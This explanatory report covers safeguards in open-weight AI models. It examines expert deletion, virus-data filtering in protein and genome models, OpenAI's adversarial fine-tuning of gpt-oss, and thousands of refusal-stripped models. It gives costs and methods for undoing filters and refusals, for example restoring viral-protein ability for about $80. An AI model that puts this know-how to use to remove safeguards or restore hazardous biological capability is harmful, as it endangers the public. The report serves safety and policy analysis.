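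Filtering forces a developer to choose one level of knowledge for everyone before training begins. Some researchers have instead tried to confine hazardous knowledge to one part of the model and remove that part before public release. The developer can then give approved users the complete model and the public a reduced one.

Gradient routing, a 2024 method, controls which weights each piece of text can change. Hazardous text updates only a chosen region of the network, which the developer later deletes. A 2025 method called SGTM applies the same principle throughout pretraining, and another, GRAM, followed in 2026. Rathi and Radford note that this approach may tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the region has begun to specialise, the model may learn to handle hazardous text there, including documents that the developer failed to label. But all three methods require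 training a model from scratch.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced a version for models that already exist, called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. A component called a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, copied from those that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and continues training under this rule:

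- hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router
- general text updates only the original experts and the router.

The training program also switches the new experts off whenever it processes general text, so the original ones must learn to manage without them. The hazardous knowledge they hold gets no more practice and fades. To keep the two kinds of text apart, REX adds a penalty based on z, the share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts:

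max(0, τ₁ − z) for hazardous text, and max(0, z − τ₂) for general text.

The penalty is zero as long as the new experts receive at least τ₁ of the weight on hazardous text and at most τ₂ on general text. At the end, the developer deletes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. They then gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. A version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's 83.2. The REX version rose only from 32.4 to 42.8.

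Jin and colleagues got this result by putting the new experts back before the fine-tuning and deleting them again afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that returned could collect in the part they were about to remove. A developer can do this while finishing a model, but someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to absorb the knowledge, and an attacker would not want to delete it. The comparison therefore does not show how well REX would resist malicious fine-tuning after release. REX's final cleaning also relies on RMU, which is easy to undo.

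The deleted experts create a risk if they leak. Jin and colleagues reattached them to the cleaned model as a routine part of their method, so a thief might be able to do the same. A company that published the reduced model would have to guard the deleted experts as closely as a complete private model, because a single leak could supply them to everyone who had downloaded the reduced model.

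## Biology models trained without virus data

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each link. They write DNA the same way. Protein and genome models train on huge collections of these strings, much as a chatbot trains on sentences.

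To train a typical protein model, a program hides some of the letters and has the model predict them from the rest. The model's error is

L = −average of ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter at each hidden position. L is zero if the model is always certain and right, and about 0.69 if it always gives the correct letter a probability of one half. A model with a low error has picked up which combinations of amino acids occur in nature. Scientists can then use it to judge whether a mutation will damage a protein, predict how the protein folds, or design a new one.

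ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, designed a glowing protein that is only 58 per cent similar to the closest known one. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the model was over 90 per cent accurate at distinguishing harmful mutations from harmless ones in a gene linked to breast cancer.

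The same abilities could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists used to distinguish between the risk from chatbots, which "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge they lacked, and the risk from biology models, which "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do more. A limit in a biology model therefore has to deter people who already know a lot of biology but may know little about training AI models.

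### What Evo 2 and ESM3 leave out

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the weights, code and training data of the biology model Evo 2. It left out data on pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, citing "potential ethics and safety risks", but kept data on viruses that infect bacteria. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when researchers prompted the model to generate the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA.

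EvolutionaryScale released a small version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion weights. The largest version has 98 billion, and the company offers some of its models only through an online service, where it can control who uses them. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the small version, states that the developers removed virus-related data, along with some proteins from organisms on an American government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also filtered harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does. EvolutionaryScale commits itself to "precautionary guardrails" in *ESM3*, so it did not need proof that the full data would be dangerous before leaving some out.

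A model that has never seen a viral protein should also be worse at lawful work, such as spotting dangerous variants and predicting mutations. EvolutionaryScale itself praises work by BioNTech and InstaDeep, which fine-tuned an earlier ESM model during the Covid-19 pandemic and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes researchers using ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, to predict where a virus was likely to mutate. They needed only one sequence of the virus and a reference to compare it with, which would help early in an outbreak, when data are scarce.

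### What filtering did to ESM-2

Neither developer published a complete matched set of filtered and unfiltered models at different sizes, so it was hard to tell how much the exclusions achieved or how long they would last. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators published such a comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2-type models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the proteins and others on filtered collections. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

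Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the widest filter raised the error L by 0.161. Since L is a logarithm, the typical probability that the model gave to a correct letter fell by a factor of

e^(−0.161) ≈ 0.85,

or about 15 per cent. On other proteins, the change was less than 1 per cent in either direction.

The researchers also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. They scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Filtering clearly lowered the scores on viral proteins only in the two largest models, by 0.068 at 650 million weights and 0.124 at 3 billion. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered score rose by 0.196 and the filtered score by 0.071, so the filtered models got only

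0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36 per cent

of the benefit of greater size. On other proteins they got 99 per cent of it. With only 31 sets of measurements for viral proteins, the 36 per cent is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent.

A third test, on predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other, gave a similar result. Filtering lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins.

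Filtering the training data removed one ability and spared the rest better than most unlearning methods did in language models. A developer may not need a very wide filter. In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. However, the wider filter's advantage grew with the size of the model.

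### What $80 buys

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, until each one predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest needed between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200. At $4 an hour, that is $47 to $79. At the same rate, the costs for all five sizes are:

| Weights in the model | Computing cost of full recovery |
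|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Restoring the ability to predict mutations cost even less, about $16 to $23 in the largest model. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones and would hardly matter to an attacker.

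The researchers think the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models. The table gives only modest support for this. Between 150 million and 3 billion weights, the model became 20 times as large and recovery about 50 times as expensive. If that trend continued up to 98 billion weights, the size of the largest ESM3, recovery would cost roughly $6,000. This estimate extends a trend from a few points far beyond the data, but the true cost would have to be a hundred times higher to be an obstacle for a well-funded group.

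The $80 covers only computing. It leaves out the work of finding and preparing the viral proteins, which the researchers already had. They consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant data are public. The figure also assumes the skill to fine-tune a model, which they acknowledge some people may not yet have. A beginner would probably also pay for several failed runs. But the researchers tested only one kind of attack and say that cheaper ones may exist.

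The study's largest omission is that it measures what it takes to restore the removed ability, but not how much danger returns with it. Full recovery means that a model does as well as an unfiltered ESM-2, which is poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models. Even a much better score would not show that someone could use the model to make a dangerous virus. The researchers say that no benchmark yet links test scores to real harm for models of this kind.

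Lawful users, such as virologists who need the missing ability, can also restore it for the same $80, so the filter harms research less than it would if it were hard to reverse.

### Tests of Evo 2

*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports a test of a version of Evo 2 with seven billion weights. Under $4 of fine-tuning (less than an hour on one H100 at $4 an hour) was enough for the model to predict sequences from excluded viruses about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on.

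The two tests had different endpoints, so Evo 2's limit isn't necessarily twenty times weaker than ESM-2's. The ESM-2 researchers continued until each model matched an unfiltered counterpart. Nobody outside Arc Institute can do that with Evo 2, because there is no public version trained on the excluded viruses. A fine-tuned Evo 2 might still be well behind one trained on them from the start.

Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 had some of the ability without any fine-tuning. Its internal activations contained enough information to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered ESM-2 could. This is a low standard, because ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins, but it shows that the filter worked less well than a casual user would have concluded from Evo 2's random-looking output.

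The researchers add that the model is still too unreliable to weaponise easily. Its predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects. They tested whether it could predict disease severity for only one type of virus, so the result may not apply to others.

### Why the limit may be weaker than in text models

O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered text models cost about $154, if each run took 17 hours. The ESM-2 researchers read the 17 hours as the total for four runs and put the cost of one at about $50. At either cost, the text models recovered only partly, while roughly the same sum restored the largest ESM-2 completely. But the text models had more than twice as many weights, and answering questions differs from predicting amino acids, so the gap between the two kinds of model may be smaller than it looks.

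If the difference is real, the most obvious explanation is the availability of data. Documents for retraining a text model are hard to collect, but protein sequences are already in public databases, in the form a model needs. This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured how long an outsider would take to assemble the data.

The evidence for size is better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that biology models are smaller than the leading language models and so easier to train, share and modify. Within the ESM-2 family, recovery took fewer resources in smaller models at every step in the table. However, the researchers trained each model only once and did not compare proteins and text directly.

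Larger models needed more data overall to catch up. They improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had put them further behind. The researchers had also expected larger models to need fewer examples, which would have made filtering less durable as models grew.

Another possibility is that a biology model can infer the missing material from what remains, because viruses obey the same chemistry as everything else. The evidence is mixed. When a filter removed only some families of viruses, ESM-2 became worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest, so each family's own data evidently mattered most. But Wei's team found information inside the unaltered Evo 2 that suggests some knowledge carries over, at least in a larger model trained on DNA.

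Protein models could be quicker to restore than text models because fine-tuning continues the same task they did in pretraining, whereas a text model has to absorb facts from documents and then use them to answer differently worded questions. Neither study tested this. The ESM-2 researchers also suspect that filtering will be less effective in protein models that can look up related sequences while they work. They base this on O'Brien's finding that filtered text models could use documents supplied in the prompt, but have not tested it on protein models.

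### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Someone who wants a model that works well on virus data can download an unfiltered one for free, such as the original ESM-2, instead of restoring a filtered one. Spending even $80 on restoration makes sense only if the result would be better than what is already available.

Some developers publish a scientific paper about a tool but keep its code and weights private, either to sell the tool or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this protection may fail if somebody can reconstruct the tool from the description. The institute tested this with SecureBio, an American non-profit. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents either a paper's abstract or its full text, along with training data, and asked them to build a working version within fixed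 limits on time and computing and without internet access.

The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN designs a sequence of amino acids to fit a given protein shape, RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, and the third is a private tool for designing molecules, which they do not name. They measured success as

fidelity = score of the rebuilt tool ÷ score of the original × 100 per cent,

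using one main measure of performance for each tool. The four agents each made three attempts at every tool with the abstract and three with the full paper.

All four agents matched the private molecule-design tool, with average fidelities between 99 and 102 per cent. This tool was the simplest of the three, and the test checked only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would be useful. On ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101 per cent when given the abstract and 109.5 per cent when given the full paper, while ProteinMPNN's own training code reached 89 per cent on the same budget. The researchers don't think the agent built a better tool overall, since it could concentrate on the one measure being scored.

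RFdiffusion3 was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent, but it was copying from a table it had built of known protein structures. The best genuine attempt, by Claude Opus 5, reached 60 per cent and produced an unnaturally narrow range of shapes. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. The tool's own training code also scored zero on this budget, so the task may have been impossible in the time allowed. A user with more money or time might do better.

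Each attempt cost an average of $12.73 for the molecule-design tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, including the agent and the computing. By contrast, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier project to rebuild the protein-folding model AlphaFold2. Righetti and colleagues warn that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biology tools. If so, a lack of skill, which the $80 figure doesn't account for, may soon stop being an obstacle. One agent, Claude Fable 5, refused the task, but a user could switch to Kimi K3, which averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper.

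Some of the agents may have remembered existing code instead of inventing their own. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and an automated check found possible or clear signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with only 3 of the 24 attempts on the private tool, whose code the agents could not have seen. The private tool's results are therefore better evidence about unreleased models, even though its test was the easiest.

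The agents also rebuilt only selected functions of each tool, and none of the tests involved viruses. More importantly, the agents received ready-made training data, as the fine-tuned ESM-2 models did. Both studies therefore suggest controlling access to data as well as models. The ESM-2 results give some reason to think this could work, because a model that lacked data on one viral family did not easily compensate with data from others. But most of the viral proteins in that study are already public, so controls introduced now would mainly protect unpublished data.

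## What developers of open-weight models rely on at release

Few people mind that a protein model contains little information about viruses. Image generators and chatbots have many more users, and in late 2022 users quickly objected to a filter introduced by the British company Stability AI.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator, in November 2022, three months after the first version. Fortune (2022) found the pictures noticeably better but reported a controversy because the company had made it harder to generate celebrities and sexual content. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, wanted to protect against child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW [sexual]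 content in an open model," he wrote.

Users accused Stability AI of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for image models without restrictions. Some of the anger was about prompts that named popular artists, which no longer worked as before. This happened because the company had also replaced the component that interprets prompts, not because of the filter. The new component had learned from data with fewer artists and celebrities.

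But the filter did make it harder for lawful users to get good images of people, because it discarded many harmless pictures of people along with the sexual ones. On 7 December the company released version 2.1, made by further training 2.0 on data from a looser filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the model drew anatomy and hands better. O'Brien's team also discarded a lot of harmless text but saw little loss on standard tests, whereas Stability AI's users noticed the loss within weeks because people were among the things they most wanted to draw.

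Mostaque also told critics that they could restore sexual content by fine-tuning, since adding material to a model is much easier than removing it. That may have satisfied some artists but weakened the case for the filter, because someone who wanted abuse images could fine-tune the model too. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders favour open models because they can run them offline, where there is little moderation. At most, the filter kept Stability AI from supplying the dangerous combination itself.

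### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI relied on testing, rather than a built-in limit, when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, with little visible effect, and had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Wallace and colleagues pointed out that developers usually test refusals only in the published model, which a determined attacker can change. They therefore modified the model as an attacker would and measured how dangerous it became.

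OpenAI first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The copy refused almost none and was as capable as before. OpenAI then used its best training methods to make the model as good as possible at biology, with web access, and separately at hacking. The company had in mind an expert attacker with a large budget who could not build such a model from scratch.

They compared the result with o3, a private OpenAI model. The company had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

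| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | one point better | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |

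In further tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

The comparison probably exaggerated the risk, because OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model but not the rival models. But its worst-case test also left out the most direct way to reverse its own filter, which was to put back the documents the filter had removed. OpenAI acknowledged that doing so might have made the model more capable.

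Training on 264 practice hacking challenges improved gpt-oss's hacking slightly at most, and it still performed worse than o3. Neither model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no limit for the training to remove. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Of the six that METR considered most urgent, OpenAI fully carried out all but one, which was to give clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but without the thresholds they cannot tell how close either model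 came to a High rating.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes its own version.

### Inkling and Ergo

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company based its case for release on its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

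The company did not think it was enough for Inkling to be weaker than the leading models. A model can also make a harmful ability easier to use, so the company considered that Inkling handles images and sound and is easy to customise.

Public scores support the claim that Inkling was not the strongest open model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies GLM 5.2 as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used after a commercial model refused to help it respond to a break-in. GLM 5.2 beat Inkling on all seven reasoning and coding tests in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). These tests measure general ability, not danger, but an attacker who could already download GLM 5.2 probably gained little from Inkling.

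Thinking Machines does not claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from Inkling. It wants to know whether filtering or later training can reduce abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". Because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, the company also advises businesses to add separate filters rather than rely on the model's refusals alone. Such filters help a company whose customers misuse its chatbot, but they do not protect against someone who downloads the weights.

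Stricter refusals would have meant rejecting more harmless requests. The model card includes results from FORTRESS, a test that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Claude Fable 5, a private model, scored 96.0 per cent on the dangerous requests but only 55.1 per cent on the harmless ones. Inkling scored 78.0 per cent on the dangerous requests and 95.9 per cent on the harmless ones.

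Hardware keeps some people from running Inkling. Even the compressed version takes eight H200 chips, or four of a newer type. At the rental price used earlier for O'Brien's attack, eight H200s cost about $36 an hour. That would put off a curious teenager but is unlikely to stop a criminal group that needs the model for a few days.

Few developers publish tests of how well their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The technical reports for most others included no tampering tests.

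When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, it promoted the model's coding ability, speed and price, and the control that open weights give customers (Amazon, 2026). Ergo scored 65.4 per cent on one of Amazon's own software tests, compared with 39.4 per cent for Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, whereas Inkling has a standard licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. A licence may give a company grounds to sue people who misuse a model, but it doesn't change what the weights can do.

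### Thousands of models that no longer refuse

OpenAI and Thinking Machines had good reason to assume that people would remove their models' refusals. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

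Other counts are of similar size. Casper found about 7,000 such models in November 2025, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. The searches used different terms, so these totals don't show that the number has since fallen. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) shows the trend better. The number of models with one common tag rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026, as making them, which used to take time and deep expertise, became much easier.

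The alterations evidently work. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 20 modified models complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified ones, which complied with 19.2 per cent of them on average.

These counts are evidence about refusals, not about knowledge that a developer has filtered out or made a model unlearn. They don't show that anyone has restored missing knowledge and shared the result. The lack of such examples is weak evidence that removing knowledge works better than training refusals, because few leading models have had much knowledge removed and fewer people would want to restore it than to remove refusals. Image generators that people have altered to make abuse images are closer to examples of restored knowledge, but some may have started from unfiltered models.

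Removing refusals can be enough to make a capable model dangerous. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of the model's improvement came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. Stokel-Walker cites a September 2026 test in which Anthropic found that a Chinese open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

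Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, but a model that never refuses requests may not have been designed for either. In early October 2026 the site removed one model marketed for offensive hacking. In November it still hosted other unrestricted models from the same creator and from several people who advertised theirs for attacks. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one model.

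Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering models without safeguards to everyone. His distinction is supported by the fact that once one person posts a modified model on a public site, anyone can download it. A developer of software for removing refusals replied that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". That may be true for most users, and a site that banned every such model would also deny them to security researchers who need answers about malicious code.

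### Testing the added-risk argument

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each asked how much their release would add to what people could already download. The reasoning follows from the condition under which reversing a limit is worthwhile. If a free model already offers the same harmful use, the price of the best substitute (S) is close to zero, so even a perfect limit on a new model prevents very little. Withholding a model weaker than the free one would deprive lawful users of it without hindering an attacker.

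For the same reason, a developer whose model trails the leaders has little incentive to build a durable limit. The argument puts the greatest burden on the developer about to release the strongest open model. Moonshot seems to have accepted this when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability, though the filter had only a modest effect.

The difficulty comes when one developer after another uses the argument. Let a(k) be the highest score of any open model on a test of dangerous ability after k releases, and suppose each developer goes ahead only if its model raises that score by at most m points. After n releases,

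a(n) − a(0) ≤ n × m.

If m is 4 percentage points, ten acceptable releases could raise the score from 40 to 80 per cent, the expert benchmark on one of OpenAI's biology tests. Four points is in the range of the altered gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. OpenAI warned that the margins of error on some tests were several points wide, so each company in turn could honestly find no clear difference.

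Open models have improved quickly. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3 on a different simulated network, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It was still well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. By December Amazon had reported that Ergo outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, private models of the previous generation, on the company's own test tasks.

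A release can also help another developer build a model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the models in Inkling's comparison table.

None of this refutes the argument for a single release, since GLM 5.2 would still have been available if Thinking Machines had withheld Inkling. But it does mean that developers also need a ceiling that does not rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute as well as added risk for this reason, and OpenAI's comparison with o3 was a step in that direction. However, others will find it hard to enforce a ceiling if only the company knows what it is.

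They also expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. Safe releases would then need new approaches, such as ways to prevent people from training a model for certain tasks. TAR and similar methods are attempts at this, but they have had no lasting success so far.

### Releasing a model in stages

Casper and colleagues think developers have options between keeping a model entirely private and publishing it at once. A company can first let a small group try the model, or offer access and fine-tuning through its own servers, and watch what people do before deciding whether to publish the weights. They see a reason not to restrict fine-tuning too tightly at this stage, since the developer wants to observe realistic misuse. However, a patient attacker can behave well until the weights are published.

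They also discuss ways to give people part of a model or a locked copy:

- In a split release, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the private part if it is small. Nobody knows how much harder that becomes in large models.
- Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved secure chips, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
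- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep control of its inputs. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Inkling has 975 billion.

Casper and colleagues regard these as intermediate steps and think hardware locking and encryption would suit only niche uses. Once the weights are public, a developer can still try to trace them, using watermarks built into the weights or other techniques that identify which model an altered copy came from. These could help investigators and researchers measure how a model spreads, but they do not stop anyone from using it.

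In practice the stages have been short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left the British and American institutes at most 11 days to test it before anyone could download it. Axios reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines had published Inkling's weights but was holding back those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Both were public by 31 July. Two weeks is enough time to find an obvious problem, but not enough for hospitals and water companies to repair their software. Thinking Machines argues that stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from models that are already out of date. It also says that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

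### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The first two duties do not apply to a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence. A company that writes its own restrictive licence may not qualify for this exemption.

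The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not say how much fine-tuning a built-in limit must survive. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its signatories promise safety measures that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Nobody has yet shown that a limit in an open-weight model can withstand a well-funded attacker, so a signatory that wants to publish a leading model mainly has to show that the model would not be dangerous without its limits.
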